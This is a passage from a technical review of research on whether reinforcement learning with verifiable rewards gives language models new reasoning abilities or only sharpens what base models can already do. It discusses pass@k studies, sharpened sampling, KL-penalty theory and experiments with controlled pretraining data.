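On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% between steps 150 and 450, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On new problems, the same 300 steps raised pass@1 by only about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The later training mostly made the model better at the problems it was practising on, and somewhat narrowed the range of other problems it could solve.

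The trade-off was much better in the first 150 steps, when pass@1 on new problems more than doubled and pass@256 fell by less than a point. On MATH-500, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%. Yue and colleagues also tried five other reinforcement learning algorithms, and all six finished a little above the base model on MATH-500 at k=256. A difference of a few problems out of 500 doesn't show that RLVR added anything, but it does mean that the base model's advantage at large k isn't universal, even in this study.

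The narrowing may occur partly because RLVR makes a model's answers less random. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of RLVR models until their output was as varied as the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Lower randomness therefore explains only part of the loss. Training with 32 sampled attempts per problem instead of 8 also raised pass@k slightly.

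### What a stronger teacher adds

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, has a pass@k well above the base model's at every k tested. Oat-Zero started from the same base model but was trained with RLVR, and the base model overtakes it as k increases.

The obvious explanation is that the teacher, R1, supplied the new methods. An RLVR model learns only from its own attempts, so it can't get a reward for a method it never tries. The distilled model trained on R1's solutions, which may use methods it would never have come up with itself. Part of its lead could also come from longer attempts, since pass@k counts attempts regardless of how many tokens each one uses.

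This comparison doesn't show where R1 got its ability. R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model. Its solutions could use methods the larger model already had, methods R1 learned through reinforcement learning, or both.

### Were all the reasoning paths already there?

Yue and colleagues go further than their pass@k curves when they conclude that all the reasoning paths of an RLVR model are already present in its base model. Their direct evidence is a measure called perplexity:

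perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log P(token) over the T tokens of an answer)

The 7B base model and its RLVR version each wrote 16 solutions to each of two randomly chosen AIME problems. The solutions were then compared by their perplexity under the base model. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The RLVR solutions had low perplexity, similar to that of the base model's own more probable solutions.

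Two problems are far too few to support a claim about all reasoning paths. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide a single crucial step. In a 1,000-token solution, one token with a probability of one in two million raises the perplexity by only about 1.5%. An RLVR solution could therefore have ordinary perplexity under the base model and still depend on a step that the base model would almost never generate.

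Some of the base model's successes may have been lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the correct answer to a given problem. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. For AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could occasionally answer them correctly without reasoning.

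On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one solution with correct reasoning and a correct answer for 24 of 25 hard problems, and the RLVR model did so for 23. On AIME, the base model did so for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the RLVR model for 4 of 6. The base model still overtook the RLVR model on the 18 AIME problems left after filtering, so easy guesses don't explain the whole pattern.

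One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as examples of the base model's correct reasoning shows how difficult this checking is. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds the four ownership figures and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel out, so it reaches the right answer, 73. The final equation is right, so the model was close to a valid solution, but a teacher wouldn't mark its working correct.

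### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built this stricter marking into a measure called CoT-Pass@K. It uses the usual formula but counts an attempt as a success only if both the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) and the answer are correct. The paper compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, the same model after RLVR training.

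When scored only on its answers, the base model caught up with the RLVR model at large K and sometimes passed it, as in the earlier study. When the reasoning was scored too, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was particularly large on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training cutoff, so the base model can't have memorised solutions to it.

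The other three tests gave less support. On MATH-500 and AMC, the base model needed only a few attempts to solve the problems with correct reasoning. On Minerva, the RLVR model showed no improvement, perhaps because DAPO's training used maths problems with whole-number answers, while many Minerva answers have a freer form.

Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to mark by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It marked each solution several times, and they report the results when at least one, most or all of the verdicts had to be positive. They also checked some of the hardest cases themselves. But because the marker learned from R1's long, explicit solutions, it may be too harsh on a base model that skips steps, especially since the reasoning had to be complete as well as accurate.

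They argue that RLVR improves reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer, because correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and reasons correctly in 20 of them. If correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, 26 attempts earn a reward, and 18 of those contain correct reasoning. Correct reasoning appears in 69% of the rewarded attempts but only 20% of all attempts, so training on the rewards makes it more common.

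This argument starts with a model that already reasons correctly some of the time. When Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training, the model's reasoning on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps, or about 320 updates to the weights. A change this fast is at least as consistent with elicitation as with learning something new. Their curves show, however, that the base model reaches correct AIME answers through correct reasoning much less often than its pass@k suggests.

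Grading the written reasoning also assumes that the model used it to reach its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 40 puzzle-like tasks, starting from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning off at successive points and checked how much the model's answer still depended on the rest. After RLVR, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks. On many of the tasks where the reasoning ended up mattering little, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. RLVR can therefore raise accuracy without making the answer depend more on the written reasoning, at least on tasks that a model can learn to solve without writing any.

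### Unfamiliar puzzles, larger models and sampling settings

Most of this evidence comes from maths, which is plentiful in pretraining data. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models with RLVR on Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in maths, code, science, logic, program simulation and table reading.

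On AIME 2024, the 7B base model caught up with its RLVR version at k=64, but the 32B base model never did. The 32B result conflicts with what Yue and colleagues found for DAPO-32B, which started from the same base model. The two RLVR models had different training data and the two studies sampled differently, so the conflict has no single obvious cause. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a stronger base model may find new ways of reasoning more easily during reinforcement learning.

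The clearest gains were on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues details such as who lives in which house and what they own. Both Guru models stayed above their base models. The 7B model's curve levelled off at around k=32, while the 32B model's kept rising across the whole range. In ordinary scoring, which gives partial credit, the Guru models got 39.4% and 45.2%. Five other RLVR models trained from the same Qwen2.5 bases on maths or science-related data got between 0.07% and 1.16%, so general practice at reasoning wasn't enough to produce these gains.

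In a smaller experiment with similar results, Cheng and colleagues trained a separate model on 3,000 problems from each domain. Scores in maths, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the model was trained on that kind of problem. They take this as a sign that RLVR elicits existing skills in subjects that were common in the pretraining data and probably teaches new ones in other subjects.

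That is a reasonable guess, but they had to infer which subjects were familiar. A model could also need practice on a type of puzzle just to learn its rules or answer format, which would be a smaller gain than learning to reason about it. Even so, the zebra puzzles are a counterexample to the claim that base models always catch up within a practical number of attempts.

Cheng and colleagues also warn that the curves depend on sampling settings. Their main evaluations used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7, which excludes many less probable tokens. RLVR tends to concentrate probability on a few tokens, so the top-p cutoff leaves only one choice at many steps, and a hundred attempts can be nearly identical. Raising the temperature or top-p improved the RLVR models' results at large k. Where two curves cross therefore depends partly on these settings, and Cheng and colleagues call pass@k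 "informative but not exhaustive" as a measure of what a model can do.

### Getting the gains without training

If RLVR mainly makes a base model's more probable solutions even more probable, it should be possible to get a similar effect by changing only how the model samples. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution:

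sharpened probability of x = p(x)^α / the sum of p(x′)^α over all possible texts x′

Here p(x) is the probability the base model gives to a whole text x. The paper sets α to 4, so a solution twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution over each token rather than over whole answers, and the results differ. Suppose the word "A" can begin only one answer, with probability 0.4, while "B" can begin three, each with probability 0.2. With α at 2, low-temperature sampling weights "A" by 0.4² and "B" by 0.6², so it chooses "B" 69% of the time. Sharpening whole answers weights "A" by 0.4² and "B" by three times 0.2², so it chooses "A" 57% of the time. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours first steps that lead to one highly probable solution over steps that lead to many less probable ones.

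The sum over all possible texts is impossible to compute, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The base model writes 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in everything written so far, and the model rewrites the text from there.
3. The algorithm keeps either the old text or the new one, using the rule below.
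4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the model adds another 192 tokens, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

probability of keeping the new text = min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

The q terms are the probabilities of rewriting one text into the other. They correct for the rewriting step's tendency to produce some texts more often than others. The algorithm never uses an answer key or a reward.

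Karan and Du compared this with GRPO training on the MATH problems. They also used HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one final answer per problem.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
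| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Sharpened sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sharpened sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

(The two base models have identical scores on HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.)

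On MATH-500, sharpened sampling achieved about 86% of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling. Much of this came from the lower temperature, which on its own achieved 67% of the gain for the maths model and 54% for the general one. Sharpened sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval, but the GRPO models had trained only on maths. The study's most striking result, a 59.8-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval, is for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned and which GRPO training had made worse at coding.

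Karan and Du also found that the GRPO model's solutions to MATH-500 clustered where the average probability per token under the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was highest. This measure has the same weakness as perplexity, but the comparison covers 500 problems instead of two. With several attempts per problem, sharpened sampling scored higher than GRPO, and at large k it matched the base model, so it didn't lose range as GRPO did.

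The rewriting takes a lot of compute. With N rewrites per block, an answer of T tokens and blocks of B tokens, the algorithm generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. For the average MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. Karan and Du point out that this is roughly the inference compute used by one pass of GRPO training over a dataset of the same size. But a developer only has to train the model once, while the extra sampling is repeated for every answer. The multiple also grows in proportion to the length of the answer. With the same settings, an answer of 6,700 tokens, the average for Olmo's "Okay" solutions, would take about 87 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

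Later methods are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports cutting the delay more than tenfold. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that much of the waste came from choosing at random where to rewrite. Most positions have only one plausible next token, so the researchers rewrote only near positions where the model was uncertain.

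These algorithms may not actually sample from the sharpened distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that with realistic amounts of computation the algorithms mostly keep whichever text is more probable. A simpler method recreated most of the gains of the faster samplers. It generated several low-temperature answers in parallel and regularly replaced the least probable with copies of the most probable. When Talwar and colleagues instead trained a model to match the sharpened distribution closely, its gains over low-temperature sampling were inconsistent.

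This matters less for the question of what base models can do, because the simpler method also relies only on the base model's own text and probabilities. The ability must have come from the base model either way. The evidence is strongest for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on maths problems they already solve about half the time. It is much weaker for problems that a base model solves once in 1,000 attempts, where the right solution may not be among the probable ones.

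### Finding the right answer without a key

A high pass@k helps a user only if they can recognise a correct answer. A user with a set of software tests or a formal proof checker can do this, and may be able to sample a base model many times instead of using a trained one. Someone asking an ordinary maths question has no such check. If a base model solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the correct answer is in its support, but the user has to find it among about 999 wrong ones.

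Majority voting works only if the right answer is more common than every wrong one. Choosing by probability also has problems. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that combining sharpened sampling with majority voting made the vote less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and test, in one case by 18.5 points.

This can happen even when each attempt becomes more likely to be correct. Suppose three different solutions, each with probability 0.1, lead to the right answer, and one solution with probability 0.15 leads to a particular wrong answer. The remaining 0.55 is spread thinly over hundreds of other wrong answers. The right answer wins a vote over many samples by 30% to 15%. With α at 4, the thinly spread answers almost disappear. The right answer's probability rises to 37%, so pass@k improves, but the wrong answer's rises to 63%, so it wins the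 vote.

A model that can produce a right answer may still rarely do so on its first attempt. In the training run by Yue and colleagues, the base model solved 69.1% of new problems within 256 attempts, but only 10.2% on the first. After 150 steps of GRPO, the model solved 25.1% on the first attempt, while the share solved within 256 had hardly changed. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, but picking out the correct one requires an answer key. The trained model had a key during training but not for the new problems, so it had learned something about producing right answers that carried over to them. Pass@k can't show whether that is a new ability or better use of an old one.

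## What theory says about going beyond the base model

Sampling experiments describe only the models and problems that researchers chose. A proof could be more general and set a limit on how far training on rewards can take any model. Most of the proofs so far treat each prompt separately, assuming that training on one problem leaves the answers to all the others unchanged. In real networks, training on one problem also affects the answers to others, so these limits constrain real models less than they appear to.

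### The best possible result of training with a KL penalty

RLHF and many versions of RLVR share an objective. For each prompt x, the trained model π should earn a high average reward r without moving too far from the model it started as, π_ref:

maximise (average of r(x, y) over answers y from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reward is a preference score in RLHF and 1 or 0 in RLVR. β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from π_ref.

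To find the best π, multiply the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then divide by the total, Z(x), so that the results add up to one:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Solving this equation for r and putting the result back into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is π*. Wu and colleagues derive the same formula, but their β is the reciprocal of the β used here.

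The formula only multiplies probabilities, so an answer that starts at exactly zero stays there however high its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, each correct answer gains a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, relative to each wrong one. If the starting model succeeds at a rate s, the new rate is

s × e^(1/β) / (1 − s + s × e^(1/β))

Reweighting can make an occasional success almost certain, raising a success rate of 1% to about 99.6%. An extremely rare success remains unlikely because even after reweighting, a rate of one in a billion rises to only about 0.002%.

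The probabilities of the correct answers all rise by the same factor, so their proportions to one another don't change. Every problem's success rate goes up or stays the same, so pass@k can't fall at any k, as Wu and colleagues prove. The losses at large k that Yue and colleagues measured must therefore come from the way real training departs from this objective's optimum.

Versions of the *Invisible Leash* paper differ on whether the update always makes the model's answers less varied. One claims that it does, but its proof uses an identity that doesn't hold in general. Another gives a counterexample in which a model starts by giving 90% probability to a wrong answer and 10% to the right one, then moves to 50% on each, which makes its answers both more varied and more accurate.

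Many developers leave out the KL penalty. As β approaches zero, the optimum given by the formula approaches the starting model with all its wrong answers removed, and Wu and colleagues treat this as the result of training without a penalty. But when β is exactly zero, any model that always answers correctly is optimal, including one that uses methods the starting model almost never tried. Only the penalty ties the optimum to the starting model, so without it the formula sets no limit.

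### When every attempt fails

The optimum also assumes that training accounts for every possible answer, but RLVR samples only a few attempts per problem. GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group's average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the success scores +0.875 and each failure scores −0.125. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

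The table compares what the optimum promises with how often a group of eight would contain a success to learn from.

| Starting success rate | Success rate at the optimum (β = 0.1) | Chance of a success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 0.08% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 0.0008% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 0.0000008% |

If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy under the KL penalty still solves it 69% of the time, but training would need 1,250 groups of samples on average to find one with a success. Most runs visit each problem only a few times. When successes are rare, the difficulty of sampling one therefore limits training in practice much more than the KL penalty does.

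Some methods do learn from groups of failures, by lowering the probability of the failed attempts. The probability they remove goes to all the other answers, most of which are also wrong. This helps if the model gives high probability to only a few wrong answers and the right answer is the next most likely, but not if there are thousands of wrong answers to eliminate.

### The support theorem

Wu and colleagues turned the sampling barrier into a theorem. It assumes that training uses only answers sampled from the current model and rewards them with 1 or 0. If the base model q gives a correct answer a probability of exactly zero, then so does the trained model π. Written with supports, which here include only correct answers, this is

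supp(π) ⊆ supp(q)

The proof goes step by step through training. Training never samples an answer that starts with zero probability, so that answer never gets an update and its probability is still zero at the next step. The trained model therefore can't solve any problem that the base model couldn't solve with unlimited attempts.

The theorem excludes almost nothing in practice because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, exact zeros rarely occur. They therefore replace zero with a small threshold, ε. But the limit that holds at zero doesn't hold at ε. For example, if ε is one in 1,000, a problem with a success rate of one in 10,000 starts below the threshold, and the ideal update raises that rate to 69%.

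They offer a separate bound for training that only penalises failed attempts. For an answer T tokens long, after K updates of step size η,

probability after training ≤ probability before training × exp(2ηTK)

They argue that the right-hand side remains negligible because it is a finite multiple of a vanishingly small quantity. This is true as ε goes to zero, but in an experiment ε is fixed and the multiplier can be very large. With η at one in a million, 5,000 tokens, and 1,000 updates, the bound allows the probability to grow 22,000-fold.

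Their measurements are better evidence than their theorem. In one comparison, they gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model and its RLVR version thousands of attempts at each of 3,404 questions in maths, science, code, facts and puzzles. The RLVR version solved 48 questions that the starting model missed, and missed 175 that the starting model solved. Losses outnumbered gains in all the models they compared. Chance affects both counts but wouldn't favour losses so consistently. The starting models had already been post-trained.

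The results for individual puzzles were more mixed. On a task that involved colouring a 20-point graph so that connected points had different colours, the starting model solved none of the puzzles at the first attempt but 90% within 4,096 attempts. The RLVR version solved 88% at the first attempt, which looks like reweighting. On the Boxnet puzzle, the starting model solved only 34.5% within 16,384 attempts, while the RLVR version reached 49.2%. On a leg-counting task, the RLVR version solved 30% within two attempts and no more within 1,024, and the starting model overtook it with 40%.

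*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the losses. Under its main assumption, training that raises pass@1 by concentrating probability always lowers the success rate on some prompt. This conclusion depends heavily on that assumption and can't hold for reward training in general, because the ideal update lowers no prompt's success rate. The paper also derives a limit on how many times two pass@k curves can cross, which researchers can calculate from each prompt's success rate before and after training.

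### Why the proofs don't bound a real network

A network uses the same weights to answer every prompt. Training on easy algebra therefore changes its answers to hard algebra, including problems it has failed on every attempt. The support proof relies on an unsampled answer keeping the same probability, but in a network that probability can rise because of what the model learns elsewhere. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because training applies it only to the training prompts.

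Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts (0.5^20), so RLVR on this problem would almost never have a success to reward. But the same steps also occur in short problems, which the model often solves. If training on the short problems raises the success rate of each step to 0.9, the model will solve the long problem about 12% of the time (0.9^20), more than 100,000 times as often as before, without ever having been rewarded for solving it.

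From there, ordinary RLVR can take over, because about 65% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success. For comparison, the KL formula applied to the long problem alone, with β = 0.1, gives a maximum of about 2%.

This doesn't contradict the support theorem, since the base model's chance of solving the long problem was small but not zero. But it means the theorem is little help in predicting which problems a trained model will solve.

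The calculation assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. Real mistakes often occur together, for example when a model misunderstands a rule and gets every step that uses it wrong. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can also do better than the product of its step accuracies. The calculation shows how a large gain could happen, but it doesn't estimate how large the gains from RLVR usually are.

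### Training on one step and testing on several

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this argument on four invented kinds of arithmetic, so that models couldn't have memorised the solutions. In one, letters stand for base-7 digits and each number is a move forward or back. For example, FWD(ad) + BACK(ef) means 3 − 33, so the correct answer is BACK(ec), or −30. The others involve reversible knitting instructions, a Rubik's cube and the settings of three code-machine rotors.

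They used GRPO to train six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, for 100 steps on problems with a single operation. They then tested the models on 800 problems with two to five operations.

Wang and colleagues classed a problem as beyond a model if all 128 attempts failed, and as feasible if at least 12.5% succeeded. After RLVR, 22.6% of the problems that had been beyond a model became feasible, and the trained models solved those problems about 60% of the time on average.

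To find out whether better single steps explained the gain, Wang and colleagues split each test problem into its operations. They gave the models the correct result of the earlier steps and measured how often the models got the next step right. The product of these step accuracies had a correlation of between 0.69 and 0.96 with accuracy on the whole problem, and whole-problem accuracy fell with the number of operations roughly as the product predicts. This is good support for the explanation, but the claim that step accuracy "strictly" governs performance is an overstatement, because a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

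Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had previously done well, while the Qwen models lost much less. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which rewards a higher average even if some skills decline. An ideal update wouldn't need this trade-off, so shared weights can evidently harm skills as well as improve them.

### Should the result be called new?

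Wang and colleagues argue that a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, and that RLVR therefore created a new capability. They acknowledge that RLVR may not have added any knowledge.

But 128 attempts is far from exhaustive. In their worked example, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. It would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, the budget that Yue and colleagues used for competition problems. Most problems like this would therefore count as beyond the model with 128 attempts but within its reach with 1,024. Raising the success rate on each step to 70% increases the overall rate to 17%, which is a very useful gain, but the model could already solve the problem occasionally.

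The starting models might also do much better with a different procedure and no training. If a model's most common answer to each operation is the right one, even if it gives that answer only 30% of the time, a simple program could solve most five-step problems by sampling each operation many times, keeping the most common result and going on to the next. The program would need no answer key, so the model would lack only reliability.

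The set-up may also exaggerate the gain. The average training reward started near zero and rose sharply within 100 steps, so some of the improvement may come from learning the notation or the answer format. Almost all of the "base" models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows what RLVR can add to an assistant rather than to a model that has only been pretrained.

The result reasonably counts as a new practical ability, because someone who needs a five-step answer can use a model that is right 60% of the time but not one that is right once in 400 attempts. It isn't evidence of a new method, since the models apply a series of operations that they could already sometimes perform. To show that RLVR can teach a model a new way of combining skills, researchers need to control its pretraining data, as the experiments in the next section do.

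### How much information a reward carries

If an ability really is missing from the base model, training has to supply it, and a reward of 0 or 1 carries very little information. For a model that succeeds at a rate s, one reward carries on average

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) bits

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% it is 0.08 bits, and at one in 10,000 it is about 0.0015 bits. A success at that last rate would provide about 13 bits, but almost every attempt is a failure that the learner could have predicted.

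A demonstration can carry much more information. For example, a 200-token demonstration carries 200 bits if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. It provides this information even if the model could not have found the answer on its own.

The training equations show the same difference. For a correct answer with probability p, supervised fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that raises log p. The simplest form of reward training moves them in the same direction, but on average only p times as far, because the model produces that answer in only a fraction p of its attempts. If the answer has a probability of one in a million, the average update is a million times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning. This is the clearest theoretical reason why distillation can teach a model answers that RLVR can't easily reach.

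But counting bits overstates the value of demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), which analyses how much information a learner acquires from rewards, points out that bits are a means to higher reward, not the goal. Most of the 200 bits in a demonstration may concern its wording. Morris and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why rewards worked better than example answers when they trained only a few parameters.

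*Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about on-policy distillation. The teacher gives one correction for each token in an answer, but some corrections change the weights in nearly the same way and others reflect peculiarities of that one answer. The number of tokens can therefore greatly overstate how much the student learns.

Morris and colleagues' model made about 90,000 attempts, each with a yes-or-no reward, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. That is far more than the 208 bits in the 13 numbers they trained, so the rewards could easily have selected values for those numbers that brought out existing skills. But 11 kilobytes can hold only a few thousand short facts at best, and yes-or-no rewards transmit facts very inefficiently.

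The same limit doesn't apply to skills, which can take a lot of practice but little information. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. It was given only the result of each game and the rules, which fit on a page, and got the rest of its skill from computation. Low information per reward is therefore a strong reason to doubt that RLVR adds many facts, but only a weak reason to doubt that it can build skills.

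### What the base model contributes to exploration

AlphaZero could start from random moves because every game ends in a result it can learn from. A language model writing random tokens would almost never complete a proof, so it needs a base model that produces useful attempts often enough for training to find them.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) finds that computationally efficient exploration requires good coverage, meaning that the pretrained model must already give enough probability to near-optimal answers. If good answers have a total probability of s, a learner that samples whole answers needs about 1/s attempts to find one. The proofs concern a simplified kind of language model and a learner that can use the pretrained model only by drawing samples from it.

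Coverage makes the idea of support more useful because it measures how many attempts a model needs to find an answer, instead of whether the answer is possible. Two base models could both have a positive probability of writing a proof, but if one needs 100 attempts and the other 10 billion, only the first writes the proof often enough for RLVR to reinforce it. This helps explain why the same training can improve one family of models a lot and another very little.

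Exploration can be more than random sampling. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that realising the full potential of reinforcement learning will require deliberately encouraging novel and varied attempts. Deliberate exploration can make better use of a limited number of attempts, but it still has to start from what the base model can write.

Breaking a problem into parts can reduce the computation needed much further. Under additional assumptions, *Is a Good Foundation Necessary* proves that exploring over several turns makes the computation depend on how well the base model covers each token, not each complete answer. In the 20-step problem, a learner that gets each step right half the time and sees only the final result needs about a million attempts. If it could check each step before going on, it would need two tries per step on average, or 40 in total.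 Ordinary RLVR gives a reward only at the end, so researchers have tried to provide intermediate checks with hints, partial solutions and easier tasks along the way.

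## Experiments with known pretraining data

No amount of sampling from a released model can show what its pretraining data contained. If a Qwen model solves a kind of puzzle only after reinforcement learning, its pretraining data may have contained thousands of those puzzles or none, and nobody outside Alibaba can check. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) calls the reliance on such models a major confounder. It singles out Qwen, a common starting point for these studies, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed the synthetic maths and code in Qwen's pretraining data.

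Some researchers therefore pretrain small models themselves on data they have chosen or generated. Others test a released model on skills they invented, which can't have appeared in its training data. Both groups know much more about what the model was trained on before reinforcement learning, but the tasks are artificial and the models are usually small.

### Word problems built from a graph

The most thorough of these experiments is in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025). Zhang and colleagues generated problems with a program that first draws a dependency graph for each one. The nodes are quantities, and the arrows show which quantities each one is calculated from. The program then picks the numbers and turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival.

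In a simplified version of one of their school problems, Westhaven City has 3 public high schools, 2 medical schools, and as many elementary schools as public high schools, and the model must find the total number of schools. The solution defines the number of each type in turn, then adds them: 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The problem doesn't include the fact that the total is the sum of the three types, so the model has to supply that step. The number of arithmetic operations, here two additions, sets the difficulty. The same graph could also describe other subjects, such as lions and elephants.

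The program has access to the graph, so it checks that every quantity appears in the solution, depends on the correct quantities and has the correct value. An attempt counts as correct only if every step and the final answer are right, so a model that reaches the right answer, 8, by wrongly adding 4 and 4 gets no credit. This removes the lucky guesses that complicate pass@k on competition problems.

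The model had 100 million parameters and followed the design of Qwen2.5. Zhang and colleagues pretrained it on 10 billion tokens of these problems, with 2 to 10 operations each. Given 128 attempts per problem, it could then solve nearly every problem in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. They then used GRPO to train copies of it, each on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations (8 to 10 according to the appendix), 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20.

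### Gains just beyond the model's reach

On familiar problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range it used. This resembles what Yue and colleagues found with released models. But the base model already solved close to 100% of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to improve.

Training on harder problems, those with 11 to 14 operations, consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42% (presumably percentage points). The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which appeared in neither training stage. When the training problems themselves had 17 to 20 operations, the reward barely moved, because the model almost never produced a correct solution to learn from. The reward also stagnated on the easiest problems, where the model had little left to learn.

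Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds real ability only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems lie at the "edge of competence", difficult but not out of reach. In another experiment, they kept the reinforcement learning problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied how many of the harder pretraining problems the base model had seen. Reinforcement learning helped most when those harder problems made up 20% of pretraining, raising pass@128 by over 22 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. When they made up more, the base model started out better and gained less.

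The gains needn't involve a new method, because getting each operation right more often greatly raises the success rate on long problems, as in the 20-step example in the last section. Harder problems also have longer solutions, so part of the gain may come from learning to continue for longer. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tried to separate length from composition using Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree of operations. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to longer lists of numbers and to tree shapes the model hadn't trained on. But models stayed weak on trees with most of the operations in the right-hand branch, even when the number of levels was the same, so the number of operations only roughly predicts how difficult a problem will be for a model.

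### How much exposure is enough?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model can transfer a skill from one kind of story to another. They pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, plus varying amounts of two-operation school problems, the simplest kind. Then they ran reinforcement learning on an equal mix of zoo and school problems across the full range of operation counts.

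When school problems made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to transfer their skills to the school stories, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems were about schools and some of those were easy. With 1%, the models transferred their skills even to problems with 20 operations, and the improvement in pass@128 reached 60%. A model pretrained without school problems may not have learned which kinds of school add up to a total, and learning this from a reward of 0 or 1 is very slow.

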